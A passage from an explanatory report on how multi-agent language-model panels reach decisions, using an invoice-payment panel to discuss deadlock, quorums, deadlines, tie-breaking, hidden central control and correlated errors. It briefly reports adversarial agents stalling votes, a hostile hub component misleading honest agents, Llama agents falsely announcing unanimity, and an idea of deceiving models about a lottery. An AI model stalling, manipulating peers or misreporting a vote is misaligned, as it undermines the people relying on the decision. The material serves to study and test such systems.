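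Most failures were timeouts. Groups rarely stopped on an invalid result, even when eight honest agents faced up to four adversaries. The rules of the game partly explain this. The honest agents won only if all their numbers matched, so they had good reason to continue while the numbers differed. The adversaries won if time ran out, and their instructions described voting to continue as "usually best". With four adversaries, stopping the game required eight of 12 votes. If all four voted to continue, any honest agent could veto stopping by doing the same.

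The decline with group size may matter less for stronger models. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) found that each model has a critical group size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely, and that this size was much larger for the most capable models. According to *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), which re-examined this result, the critical size was about 50 for Llama 3 70B and at least about 1,000 for more capable models. In the underlying equation, an agent adopts the leading opinion with probability ½[tanh(βm) + 1], where m is the size of the lead and β is how strongly the model follows a majority. If 60% of a group favours one option, m is 0.2. The expected majority then grows to 69% in the next round if β is 2, but shrinks to 59% if β is 0.9, in which case the group never settles. For some models, β falls as the group grows, and the critical size is the size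 at which β reaches 1. A panel of five is far below these sizes, so if it stalls, its rules or instructions are a more likely cause than its size.

Ersoz (2026) tested unanimity in *12 Angry AI Agents* by re-enacting the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit a murder defendant. Twelve agents read the case file and descriptions of the film's jurors, and voted every twelve turns. If three votes in a row brought no changes, the run ended as a hung jury. This happened in 17 of 18 runs, all well short of the 150-turn limit.

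Ersoz's explanation is that the agents strongly tended to keep their initial positions, which the paper calls anchoring. Juries of GPT-4o agents averaged about one changed vote per run, even when instructed not to cling to their first instinct. Juries of Llama-4-Scout agents averaged two without that instruction and six with it. Ersoz suggests that GPT-4o agents change their votes less often because the model's training relied more heavily on human feedback. But the two models differ in many other ways, and Ersoz acknowledges that GPT-4o's training details are not public.

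The design also made agreement difficult. In 12 of the 18 runs, the descriptions assigned each juror's first vote. One juror was "absolutely certain the boy is guilty", and the lone dissenter had prepared arguments against the evidence, so the jury could not be unanimous if both stayed in character.

The quorum affected the outcome as much as the agents' rigidity did. In the three standard runs with GPT-4o, the jurors changed only three votes in total, so at least eight of the twelve still favoured conviction at the end of each run. A two-thirds quorum would have convicted the defendant every time, the verdict that the film's jurors came to reject. Llama agents also sometimes announced that the jury was unanimous when it wasn't, so a program should count the votes rather than rely on a component's summary.

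Other experiments show that models can change position readily. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from different providers judge whether computer programs were correct. On the 291 programs for which every model gave a readable verdict in every round, the panel was unanimous 39.5% of the time before discussion and 95.2% after one round. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, and 96.3% of the changed verdicts followed the majority. Asking each model to reconsider, without showing it any other verdicts, was enough to produce about 80% of the increase in unanimity.

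Ruan and colleagues found that, after reading others' answers to general knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B changed 64 of 100 answers and DeepSeek-R1 changed one. Anchoring therefore seems to depend on the model and its instructions.

### Deadlock, delay, switching and refusal

An undecided panel is deadlocked only if its rules permit no decision and nothing in the system will change that. For example, if A waits to vote until B has checked the supplier's bank details, and B waits to check them until A has voted, neither will ever act.

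Incompatible standards have the same effect. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026), which proposes ways to waste the resources of automated scam systems, describes three reviewers who must all agree. One accepts only a mathematical derivation, another demands evidence from running code, and the third rejects any early agreement. This fits the definition of a livelock in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), because the reviewers remain active without making progress. The paper reserves "deadlock" for cases in which nobody can act, but a company waiting for an answer gets none in either case.

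Experiments do not always separate deadlock from delay. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) used a classic puzzle in which five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left, each waits for a fork that a neighbour holds. When the agents acted simultaneously, the reported deadlock rate ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 13% for random choices. But these rates include episodes that ran out of time. When the agents took turns, Claude Opus 4.5 still had a rate of 60%, largely because its agents kept waiting when they could have ended the stand-off by acting.

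In slow agreement, the votes are converging and the panel only needs more time. In Ruan and colleagues' study, groups of three models took an average of 2.0 rounds to agree on school mathematics and 4.1 on competition problems. A three-round limit would have cut off many of the discussions of competition problems just before they reached an answer. On those problems, the slowest model took 371 seconds per round and the fastest took 6.

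In endless switching, the votes keep changing without converging. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, this happens to two components that have no stubbornness and give no weight to their own previous views. If one starts with "pay" and the other with "hold", they swap positions in every round. A single change of majority, however, may be progress. In an example from Ruan and colleagues, three agents answer 17, 17 and 13, and one of the agents that answered 17 finds its mistake and changes to 13, the correct answer.

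Reducing switching does not necessarily improve decisions. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer. They found that a hierarchy among the agents reduced switching but not the overall failure rate. The agents agreed too early in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones.

A panel is right not to decide when the evidence is too weak. In Shu's experiment, the initial majority of the seven models was right on 82.2% of all the programs, but on only 65.3% of those that split the models four to three. Requiring five votes for either verdict would have left those programs, 16% of the total, undecided, and the panel would have been right on 85.5% of the rest. The payment panel could use a similar rule to find the invoices that most need a person's attention.

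Under a fixed quorum, an unreadable vote has the same effect as a refusal, although it may reflect a formatting error and not a doubt about the invoice. Shu excluded a program as soon as any model gave an unreadable verdict. Of the programs excluded in the first round of discussion, 31% had originally split the panel four to three, compared with 4% of those that remained.

To use disagreement as a warning, the company has to count the votes before the components read one another's answers. By the third round of discussion in Shu's experiment, every wrong decision was unanimous, so even requiring a unanimous vote would not have blocked any of them.

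## Decision speed, deadlines and tie-breaking

A panel that could eventually agree may still decide too late. If a supplier cuts off the cold store's power on Friday, a correct decision on Saturday will not save the stock. Limiting dominance slows decisions because the system has to wait for components it could otherwise ignore and often has to run more rounds of discussion. It also uses more computation.

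### Waiting for the slowest component

Suppose each of the five components answers before the deadline with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that all five answer in time is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The probability that at least four do is 0.95⁵ + 5 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05, or about 98%. A system that needs every answer therefore misses about 23% of its deadlines, while one that can act on four misses about 2%. With ten components, all would be on time only about 60% of the time.

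Independence also matters for meeting deadlines. If all five models run on one provider's servers, an outage there can stop all five, so being able to act on four answers doesn't help.

Under a fixed quorum, a late or unreadable answer has the same effect as a refusal. In the previous section, the quorum of four paid 53% of genuine invoices. If 5% of answers also arrive too late to count, it pays only 46%.

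Real models differ greatly in speed. On school mathematics problems, Ruan and colleagues found that the fastest of three models took an average of 1.3 seconds per round and the slowest 15.2 seconds. On competition problems, at the speeds and number of rounds given in the previous section, waiting for the slowest model in each round takes about 25 minutes. Waiting only for the second answer takes about two minutes if the number of rounds stays the same. The company can't solve this by removing one slow model, because DeepSeek-R1 was slowest in 50% of rounds on the school problems, GPT-5 mini in 42% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 8%.

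A simple majority vote among five components can stop as soon as three agree, because the remaining votes cannot change the result. If components approve a genuine invoice with probability 0.7 and their speed is unrelated to their vote, the first four votes decide 74% of genuine invoices without waiting for the fifth.

Stopping early during deliberation is riskier, because the components never receive the answers that the system cancelled. Ruan and colleagues built a system, Aegean, that ends a discussion once enough models give the same answer for a set number of consecutive rounds. It reduced delays by a factor of 1.2 to 20 compared with existing methods, and accuracy stayed within 2.5%. But acting on the first answers to arrive gives fast models more influence. In the school mathematics rounds, Gemini was among the first two to answer 92% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only half the time.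 If A is the payment panel's best component because it reasons for longest, a system that acts on the first answers would often decide without it.

Aegean's proof that later answers are never worse than earlier ones also assumes that a model shown several solutions produces one at least as good as the best of them, which is doubtful. When Llama 3.1 8B read DeepSeek-R1's solutions to competition problems, its accuracy rose from 3% to 54%. DeepSeek-R1 had been right on 70%, so Llama must have read a correct solution and still answered wrongly on at least 15% of the problems.

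### How resistance slows agreement

Components that resist one another's influence are harder to dominate but take longer to agree. A hub-and-spoke discussion, in which one component (the hub) exchanges messages with all the others and they hear only from it, shows how much longer. Suppose nobody has a fixed initial view that keeps pulling them back. In each round, the hub keeps a fraction a of its previous view and takes the rest from the average of the others. Each of the others keeps a fraction b and takes the rest from the hub. If h is the hub's view and m is the average of the others, then

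new h = a·h + (1 − a)·m,

new m = b·m + (1 − b)·h.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

new h − new m = (a + b − 1)(h − m).

Each round therefore multiplies the size of the gap between the hub and the average of the others by |a + b − 1|, the rate that Abedini and colleagues derive for the hub's approach to its final view. If a and b are both 0.8, the factor is 0.6, and the gap falls below 5% of its original size in 6 rounds. If both are 0.9, the factor is 0.8, and this takes 14 rounds.

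The others can still disagree among themselves after that. Any two of them receive the same input from the hub, so the difference between their views shrinks only by the factor b each round. When b is 0.8, the difference takes 14 rounds to fall below 5% of its initial size, and when b is 0.9, it takes 29.

The same two numbers determine the hub's share of the final view, which is (1 − b)/(2 − a − b) according to Abedini and colleagues' formula. The table compares four settings for a panel of five, in which an equal share would be 20%.

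| Hub's resistance, a | Others' resistance, b | Hub's share of the final view | Rounds until hub and average differ by under 5% | Rounds until the others differ by under 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% | 6 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 14 | 29 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 20% | 11 | 59 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% | 1 | 14 |

Making all the components equally resistant slows the discussion without reducing the hub's share. Making only the others more resistant reduces its share, but full agreement then takes 59 rounds. Having the hub give less weight to its own view brings it down to an equal share with no delay. The company might do this by instructing the hub to report the average of the views it receives, provided the company can check that the hub complies.

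In Abedini and colleagues' experiments, views usually settled in fewer than ten rounds. The models may have been less resistant than those in the slower rows of the table, or their stubbornness may have kept their views from changing enough to reach agreement. In the second case, waiting longer would not help.

### Voting, consensus and the number of rounds

Lars Kaesberg's experiments are the most direct comparison of voting with consensus. They are reported in *Voting or Consensus* and in more detail in his thesis, *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*. Three copies of one Llama 3 model, each with a different expert persona, discussed a question. Under the consensus rules, they spoke in turn, each stating whether it agreed with the previous message, and the discussion ended when enough of them agreed. Under the voting rules, they discussed for three rounds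 and then voted. If the vote was tied, they held another round, up to a limit of five.

The table shows average scores for three consensus rules and three voting rules. It leaves out approval voting, which often failed to produce a decision. The last column gives the score of a single copy of the larger model reasoning step by step.

| Task | Small model, voting | Small model, consensus | Large model, voting | Large model, consensus | Large model alone |
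|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 | 75.5 |
| Harder knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 | 60.8 |
| Expert science (GPQA) | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 | 45.9 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 | 68.0 |
| Multi-step questions (StrategyQA) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 78.2 |
| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 | 66.8 |
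| Advanced mathematics | 8.4 | 9.7 | 12.0 | 23.2 | 26.7 |

*Voting or Consensus* recommends consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks. But voting's 13.2-point lead, mentioned in the first section, came from the small model and almost entirely from two of the three reasoning tasks. Its lead on murder mysteries is suspect because, according to the thesis, the small model had trouble following the instructions for that task under the consensus rules. With the large model, that lead disappeared, and consensus was far ahead on mathematics. Voting kept its advantage only in reading comprehension, and even there consensus did better on questions that the text did not answer. The type of task is therefore a weak guide to which rule to use. A single large model also beat both the voting and consensus averages on five of the seven tasks, so sometimes the company should use neither.

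Consensus was faster, averaging 1.42 rounds compared with 3.38 for voting. Much of this difference comes from the voting rules, which did not allow a vote before the third round. According to the thesis, consensus took about five times as long to compute as one step-by-step answer, and voting took about 15 times as long. These figures are rough because they include time requests spent waiting in a queue.

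Stricter agreement added little delay. On general knowledge questions, the small model needed about 1.3 rounds on average for majority consensus and 1.7 for unanimity. But the copies tended to polish the first speaker's answer instead of proposing their own, so a quick consensus could mostly reflect one component. When every copy had to write its own first draft, accuracy on the multi-step questions rose by 3.3 points on average. It rose by 7.4 points under voting rules when the copies also saw only one another's solutions from the previous round. Components can write their first drafts at the same time, so limiting the first speaker's influence this way need not take longer.

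Kaesberg also varied the number of rounds before the vote from one to ten, using the small model and the multi-step questions. Accuracy fell slightly with more rounds, although the results were noisy and jumped at the tenth. Increasing the number of copies from one to ten instead improved accuracy slightly. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), more rounds likewise brought little benefit, while going from two to six agents raised accuracy from 53.4% to 56.6% on a set of mathematics problems. *L-MAD* (2026) reports a modest gain from more agents in legal reasoning. This suits a company with a deadline, because extra components can work in parallel but extra rounds have to follow one another. The company would still need a rule for acting without the slowest components.

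A few rounds can be worthwhile. In a pilot test on 50 expert science questions, *When Order Matters* (2026) found that most of the gain in accuracy came by the fourth round, and by then unanimity had also nearly stopped rising. *HCP-MAD* (2026) also got its best results with four rounds, and attributes the lack of further gains to persistent deadlock and to agents exchanging answers.

Theorists disagree about whether to expect any gain from discussion. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts two theoretical models. In Choi and colleagues' martingale model, discussion neither helps nor hurts on average. In the other, components infer a hidden concept from one another's answers and can beat their initial majority vote under certain conditions. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. If components are good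 at using criticism, discussion helps, but the gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so each doubling adds roughly the same amount. Reading the same messages also makes the components' answers more alike, which reduces the value of a final vote.

*Who Convinced Whom?* measured this loss of independence in groups of three small models. The number of effectively independent voters fell over twelve rounds of debate. Three rounds improved accuracy to a limited extent but produced more unanimous wrong answers than having the models reconsider alone. On this evidence, the payment panel should probably stop after three or four rounds, even if it has time for more.

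### A fast path with a slower check

The company could save more time by convening the full panel only for cases that need it. In a fast-path design, a quick solver answers first, and a supervising component either accepts the answer or calls a slower solver. SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI), an architecture from Francesca Rossi of IBM and colleagues, works this way. Rossi, quoted in Brodsky's *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?*, explains that the process ends with the fast answer if it is plausible and the stakes are low.

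In *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2021), the supervisor weighs the resources available, those the slow solver is expected to need, the reward for a correct answer and the fast solver's confidence. The design does not treat slow solvers as always better. Since supervision also takes time, *Fast and Slow Planning* (2023) divides it into a quick check of whether the fast answer is good enough and a more careful choice of what to do if it isn't.

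Suppose component B answers in two seconds, the full panel takes another 40, and the supervisor accepts B's answer on 80% of invoices. The average time falls to 2 + 0.2 × 40 = 10 seconds. But B now decides 80% of invoices alone, and any balancing within the panel affects only the other 20%. This may be acceptable for small invoices, where each mistake would cost the company little.

*A Neurosymbolic Fast and Slow Architecture for Graph Coloring* (2024) describes a first version of SOFAI in which the supervisor chose between solvers by comparing the fast solver's confidence with a threshold. Like the cascade described earlier, this design misses confident mistakes. Escalating payments above a set amount avoids this problem, because the company can read the amount from its own records. A fraudster could still split one large invoice into many small ones, so the threshold should apply to a supplier's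 total over some period. Random checks, like those suggested for routers, would show how often B is wrong.

A later version checks the answer itself. Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, used a small IBM model, Granite 3.3 8B, as the fast solver and DeepSeek R1 8B, a model trained to reason at length, as the slow one. A program tested each fast answer and listed its errors, and the fast model tried again, up to 15 times in the main tests. If it still failed, the slow model took over. When the task was to colour a network of 25 points so that no two connected points shared a colour, the combined system solved 42% of the problems and the slow model alone solved 2%. When the task was to repair faulty Python programs, they solved 70% and 37%.

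The comparison gives the combined system an advantage, because the fast model got many corrected attempts while the slow model working alone got none. Much of the gain may come from the checking program. The effect on speed is also unclear, because the study concludes that the combined system is faster but elsewhere describes the slow model as faster on average. The payment company has no program that can detect whether an invoice is fraudulent, so its supervisor would have to rely on weaker evidence.

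Showing the slow model the fast model's failed attempts improved its repairs to programs but made it worse at colouring networks. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that earlier attempts help when an answer needs only a local fix and mislead when it may need rethinking from the start. Judging an invoice is probably more like the second case, since one false assumption about the supplier can undermine the whole assessment. The company should therefore withhold B's verdict when it calls in the other models, because seeing it may let B influence even the decisions that are not left to B alone.

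The supervisor controls when the other components can contribute, although Rossi describes it as "a conductor, not a dictator". The section on hidden central control examines this kind of power.

### Five ways to end a deadlock

Some cases will reach the deadline undecided because the votes are tied, the votes cannot meet the quorum, or components are waiting for one another. A yes-or-no vote among five components can tie only if at least one vote is missing. With the probabilities used above, exactly one answer is late on 20% of invoices. When that happens, the other four components split evenly on 26% of genuine invoices, so about 5% of all genuine invoices would end in a tie.

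The simplest remedy is a default action, such as holding the payment. It takes no time, but it lets any component that prefers the default get its way by stalling. A default can also leave the decision to one agent, as the previous section noted of Kaesberg's voting rules. This happened most under approval voting, which let each agent approve as many answers as it liked. The agents often approved all of them, and 59% of the general knowledge questions were still tied after five rounds. (Whoever chooses the default also gains power, as the next section explains.)

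Another option is to lower the quorum over time, for example from five approvals in the first hour to four in the second and three after that. This gives the components time to find new evidence and a person time to step in. But if no component changes its vote, the panel pays the same invoices as it would with a quorum of three from the start, only later. With that quorum, it paid 84% of genuine invoices and 16% of frauds. A majority that votes to pay can therefore wait for the quorum to fall without addressing the minority's objections. A company that needs four approvals to protect large invoices shouldn't lower the quorum for those invoices.

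A rotating chair breaks ties with a casting vote, and a different component takes the role each time. If four components remain and there is no casting vote, so a tie means holding the payment, each component's vote decides the outcome in 37.5% of the combinations of the others' votes. With a casting vote, the chair's vote decides the outcome in 75% of combinations and each other component's in 25%. Each component still averages 37.5% over many invoices, so rotation keeps power equal in the long run but gives the chair more power on each invoice. A fraudster who knew the schedule could submit an invoice when the weakest component was in the chair. Drawing the chair by lot after the invoice arrives would prevent this.

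In Ruan and colleagues' Aegean, a leader collects the answers and sends them out again. If the leader stops responding, the other components elect a replacement, which continues from the most recent set of answers that a majority can supply. This prevents one failed component from blocking the panel, though detecting the failure and holding the election take time. Replacing the leader does not settle a disagreement between working components.

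A lottery weighted by support always produces a decision. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) proposes one for someone who is unsure which moral theory is right. In an imagined parliament, each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

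This gives even a small minority some chance of winning, so a majority can't ignore it. It also encourages compromise, because every vote for an option that others dislike increases the risk that the option wins. In Newberry and Ord's example, a diner chooses between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. A theory with 40% of the delegates favours the pie, and the other three theories strongly oppose it. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on the curry, which none of them strongly opposes.

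The lottery sometimes picks an option with very little support, which is a serious drawback for factual questions. If five components are each independently right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 84% of the time, but the lottery is right only 70% of the time, because the correct answer gets 70% of the votes on average. The company would lose the whole benefit of asking five components, so it should use a lottery only for exact ties or for choices between values, such as which of two honest suppliers to pay first.

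Newberry and Ord have the delegates bargain as if a lottery would decide the outcome, but then choose the option with the most votes. This prevents an option with few votes from winning by chance. They admit that real politicians would eventually notice the deception, but their delegates are imaginary. A company could try the same method with its models, but a model that read the records of past decisions could discover that no lottery takes place.

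The last method comes from honeybees. When a swarm needs a new nest, scouts inspect possible sites and recruit other scouts by dancing. Thomas Seeley and colleagues reported in 2012 that scouts for rival sites also inhibit one another, and that a scout may give a stop signal to one dancing for a different site. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* explains that a bee that receives several of these signals becomes uncommitted again. The swarm decides when enough scouts support the same site. According to *A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making*, this inhibition lets the swarm adjust how quickly it decides and break deadlocks between equally good sites.

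The paper's equations show how. Let x₁ and x₂ be the fractions of scouts committed to two equally good sites, and u the fraction that is uncommitted. Scouts discover each site at rate γ, abandon it at rate α, recruit others at rate ρ and inhibit rivals at rate σ. Then

rate of change of x₁ = γu − αx₁ + ρx₁u − σx₁x₂,

and the same holds for x₂ with the two sites exchanged. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the discovery and inhibition terms, so a lead x₁ − x₂ grows at the rate ρu − α. Inhibition still matters because it keeps more scouts uncommitted, and the leading site recruits more of them.

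When γ = 0.1, α = 0.2 and ρ = 1, a swarm without inhibition settles with 42% of scouts at each site and 16% uncommitted, so neither site can reach a quorum of half. With inhibition at σ = 1, any small lead grows until one site has 77% of the scouts and the other has 3%. Chance determines which site wins, but this does no harm because the sites are equally good.

A payment panel could copy this by letting components send stop signals to those they disagree with. After several signals, the recipient would drop its verdict and re-examine the invoice from scratch. However, "pay" and "hold" are rarely equally good, and with only five components, a chance lead could easily favour the wrong one. The method also puts the most pressure on minorities. If only A flags possible fraud, it can receive stop signals from four components, while the others can each receive them only from A. The panel would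 break deadlocks faster, but often by making the only component that had detected a problem drop its verdict.

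## Hidden central control

Equal weights and a strict cap do not guarantee shared control. One component may carry all the messages or write the final answer, the owner may steer the system through its settings, and several components may make the same mistakes and so act as one component. The company cannot see any of this in a list of weights, so it has to test for it.

### The component in the middle

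Suppose B to E cannot read one another's answers and receive messages only from A, which makes A a hub. Abedini and colleagues worked out what happens if the hub never changes its view. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, each of the other components settles on a mixture of its own initial view and the hub's. The hub's portion of that mixture is the component's susceptibility, s, which is lower for components that are more stubborn or that keep more of their previous view in each round. The system then averages all N final views. The hub contributes 1/N through its own view and s/N through each of the others, so its influence share is

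share = 1/N + s(N − 1)/N.

With six components and a susceptibility of 0.6, a hub that never moves has a share of 67%.

This formula does not include the weight that the others assign to the hub. Each component's attention to its sources must add up to one, so a component whose only source is A gives A all of its attention. Lowering A's trust score therefore changes nothing unless it also makes the others more attached to their own views.

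Attention does matter in a fully connected group, where every component reads all the others. If each of them gives A a fraction w of its attention and A never moves, then

share = 1/N + sw(N − 1) / (N(1 − s(1 − w))).

A's share is 36% when w = 0.2 and falls to 28% when w is halved to 0.1. The table also covers a component at the edge, which can reach the others only through an honest hub. All the calculated figures assume six components and a susceptibility of 0.6.

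| A's position | A's share, w = 0.2 | A's share, w = 0.1 | Attention A needs for a share above half | Honest answers misled in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 67% | 67% | Makes no difference | 65% |
| Fully connected | 36% | 28% | 44% | 33% |
| Edge | 26% | 22% | 97% | 24% |

The last column gives the share of honest components' answers that one bad component turned from right to wrong in Abedini and colleagues' groups of six, averaged over six language models. These shares happen to be close to the calculated ones, but they measure something different, and the susceptibility of 0.6 is only an assumption. The experiments do support the predicted order of the three positions, which held across the models.

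Adding components does little to weaken a hub. In a fully connected group of 100 components with equal attention weights, A's share of the influence falls to about 2.5%, but as a hub it would still have 60%. In a panel of five, a hub that never changes its position has more than half of the influence once the others' susceptibility exceeds 0.375.

These hubs were hostile or immovable. A hub that only passes on the average of what it receives can have the same influence as the other components, as the earlier hub-and-spoke example showed. To find out which kind of hub it has, the company could plant the same wrong first answer in each component in turn and count how many final decisions change. If the error changes the most decisions when it starts with A, the company could swap A with another component and repeat the test. If errors planted in A's old position still change the most decisions,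 the cause is the network. If errors planted in A still do, the other components are probably deferring to A or finding it persuasive.

### Summaries, agendas and fallback rules

A summariser can overrule every other component, even in a design like Bandara and colleagues', which they call "consensus-driven". But it might not use that power. Ko and colleagues' representatives also decided alone, and some of them adopted almost any answer that all their peers supported. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues' trained decider seems to have worked out many answers by itself. A diagram of the system would look much the same in both cases.

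The company can tell them apart by storing the five components' answers, giving the same answers to several different summarisers, and counting how often the decision changes. It should also compare each summary with a simple majority vote. If the summariser departs from the majority on 15% of invoices, someone should read those cases, because the summariser determined the outcome rather than the vote. A summariser that never departs from the majority could be replaced by a line of code that counts the votes.

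The order in which a group votes on its options can also determine the result. In the earlier example of inconsistent majorities, most of the three components prefer paying to holding, holding to rejecting, and rejecting to paying. If the group first votes between paying and holding, paying wins and then loses to rejecting. If it starts with holding and rejecting, holding wins and then loses to paying. The option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order chooses the outcome, even though every component votes honestly.

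In 1976, the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved a much more general result for majority votes on proposals that vary in two or more dimensions. If every proposal loses to at least one other, someone who controls the agenda can lead honest voters from any proposal to any other through a series of majority votes.

Dividing a budget shows how this can happen in two votes, even when every component votes honestly. Suppose three components each want as much as possible of a budget of 100 to go to a different supplier. The group starts from a split of 34, 33 and 33. The agenda setter first proposes 50, 50 and 0, which the first two components prefer, and then 97, 0 and 3, which the first and third prefer.

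This kind of control is impossible when there is a single vote between paying and holding, or when one option beats all the others. For other decisions, the company can rerun the vote with the options in a different order and see whether the winner changes.

The order of options can affect a decision even without a series of votes. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* cites earlier research in which language models' votes depended on the order of the options, though less so for stronger models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models chose the better of two responses, and all nine leaned towards the one labelled A, despite an instruction to avoid such bias. Combining votes cannot remove a bias that all the models share. This bias is easy to remedy, because the system can shuffle the options separately for each component.

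A fallback rule such as Kaesberg's, which adopted the first agent's answer when the rounds ran out, can concentrate power even more. Suppose the payment panel gives all five components equal votes, requires four votes to pay or to hold, and adopts A's answer if neither side gets four. A's answer then prevails unless the other four all disagree with it, just as it did when A had 40% of the weight in a yes-or-no vote.

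The fallback would also apply often. If each component approves a genuine invoice with probability 0.7, neither side reaches four votes on 44% of genuine invoices. Missing votes make this more likely. *Decision Protocols* describes a citizens' task force on public housing, studied in 1994, whose two-thirds voting rule failed because some members stayed away strategically. A component that is slow or returns unreadable answers could have the same effect. The company should therefore record every use of the fallback, then recalculate those decisions with a different component's answer as the default.

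### Whoever sets the weights

Abedini and colleagues' trust scores protected groups from a bad component, but they gave power to the system's owner, who had to score every component against known answers. The researchers had assumed an open network with no central authority, and they acknowledge that the trust mechanism changes this assumption.

An owner can favor one component through the choice of test, without interfering in any single decision. Suppose component A is right on nine of ten construction invoices and five of ten travel invoices, while component B has the opposite record. If trust is the square of accuracy, a test on construction invoices gives A a score of 0.81 and B a score of 0.25. A test on travel invoices reverses the scores. Both tests mark the answers fairly, but the choice between them determines which component has more influence.

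Caps give the owner similar freedom. Because voting power changes in jumps, a large reduction in the cap may leave A's power intact, while a small one may remove more than half of it. The payment threshold also matters. If it were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the company would hold the original invoice even with equal weights.

The owner might also hand this power back to a component by letting A, the company's strongest model, mark the others' answers, since the company rarely learns whether an invoice was genuine. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when one model's answers replace the answer key. The judges tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same developer, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it makes the same mistake. They underrated more accurate models.

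If a component, A, marks the others by comparing their answers with its own, its errors distort their scores. When A is right on 90% of invoices, a perfect component would score only 90%, while a copy of A would score 100%. Trust scores based on these marks would favour components that repeat A's errors. A's answers could then dominate the system's decisions through those components, even with a strict cap on A's own weight.

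The company can test the owner's influence without running the models again, by storing the components' answers and recalculating past decisions under other settings. It might try caps from 0.25 to 0.40 and thresholds from 0.45 to 0.55. If many decisions change, they depend heavily on the owner's choices. The company would have to rerun the discussion to test settings that affect it, such as trust scores that the components read.

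Somebody has to choose the settings, so this test cannot remove the owner's power. The company can at least record who made each change and why, and forbid changes to the settings for a case once the components have answered. It should also base trust scores on confirmed outcomes wherever it has them.

### Components that fail together

Suppose B, C and D are versions of one base model and always vote alike. Each has 20% of the weight, but together they cast three of the five votes and decide the outcome for every invoice. If every component is right 70% of the time, the panel is also right 70% of the time, compared with 84% if all five were independent.

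Most components are neither independent nor identical, so it helps to estimate how many independent votes a panel is worth. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short derivation. Suppose n components are equally accurate and the correlation between any two components' errors is r. The variance of their average vote is then (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of a single vote. For m independent votes, it would be 1/m times. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes,

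m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The effective number of independent votes among n components equals n if their errors are uncorrelated and 1 if their errors are identical. As n grows, it approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between errors, so with a correlation of 0.4 even a thousand components count as fewer than 2.5 independent votes. The formula comes from survey research, where Leslie Kish published it in 1965.

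Kohli applied it to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine together were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

People disagree on many of the questions, and the "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

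Choosing models from different companies may not help much. Kohli found an average correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number of models to 1.9, because the best models tended to fail on the same questions.

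Kim, Garg and colleagues found clearer effects of shared origin in a much larger sample. On a leaderboard with 349 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Sharing a developer was associated with about seven more percentage points of agreement, and so was sharing a base architecture. On a second leaderboard, with 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random picks.

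More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Knowing who developed each model is therefore a poor substitute for measuring its errors. These models are now old, and if greater accuracy still goes with more similar mistakes, the mistakes of newer models may be even more alike.

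Shared errors also limit the benefit of averaging estimates. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models answered Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates. The models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 after adjustments for extreme values. With a correlation of 0.65, five models are equivalent to 1.4 independent estimates. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than models from different families.

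Some reported correlations are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 among the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It defined error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Models that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure without sharing any mistaken belief. Part of the correlation therefore comes from events that nobody could predict.

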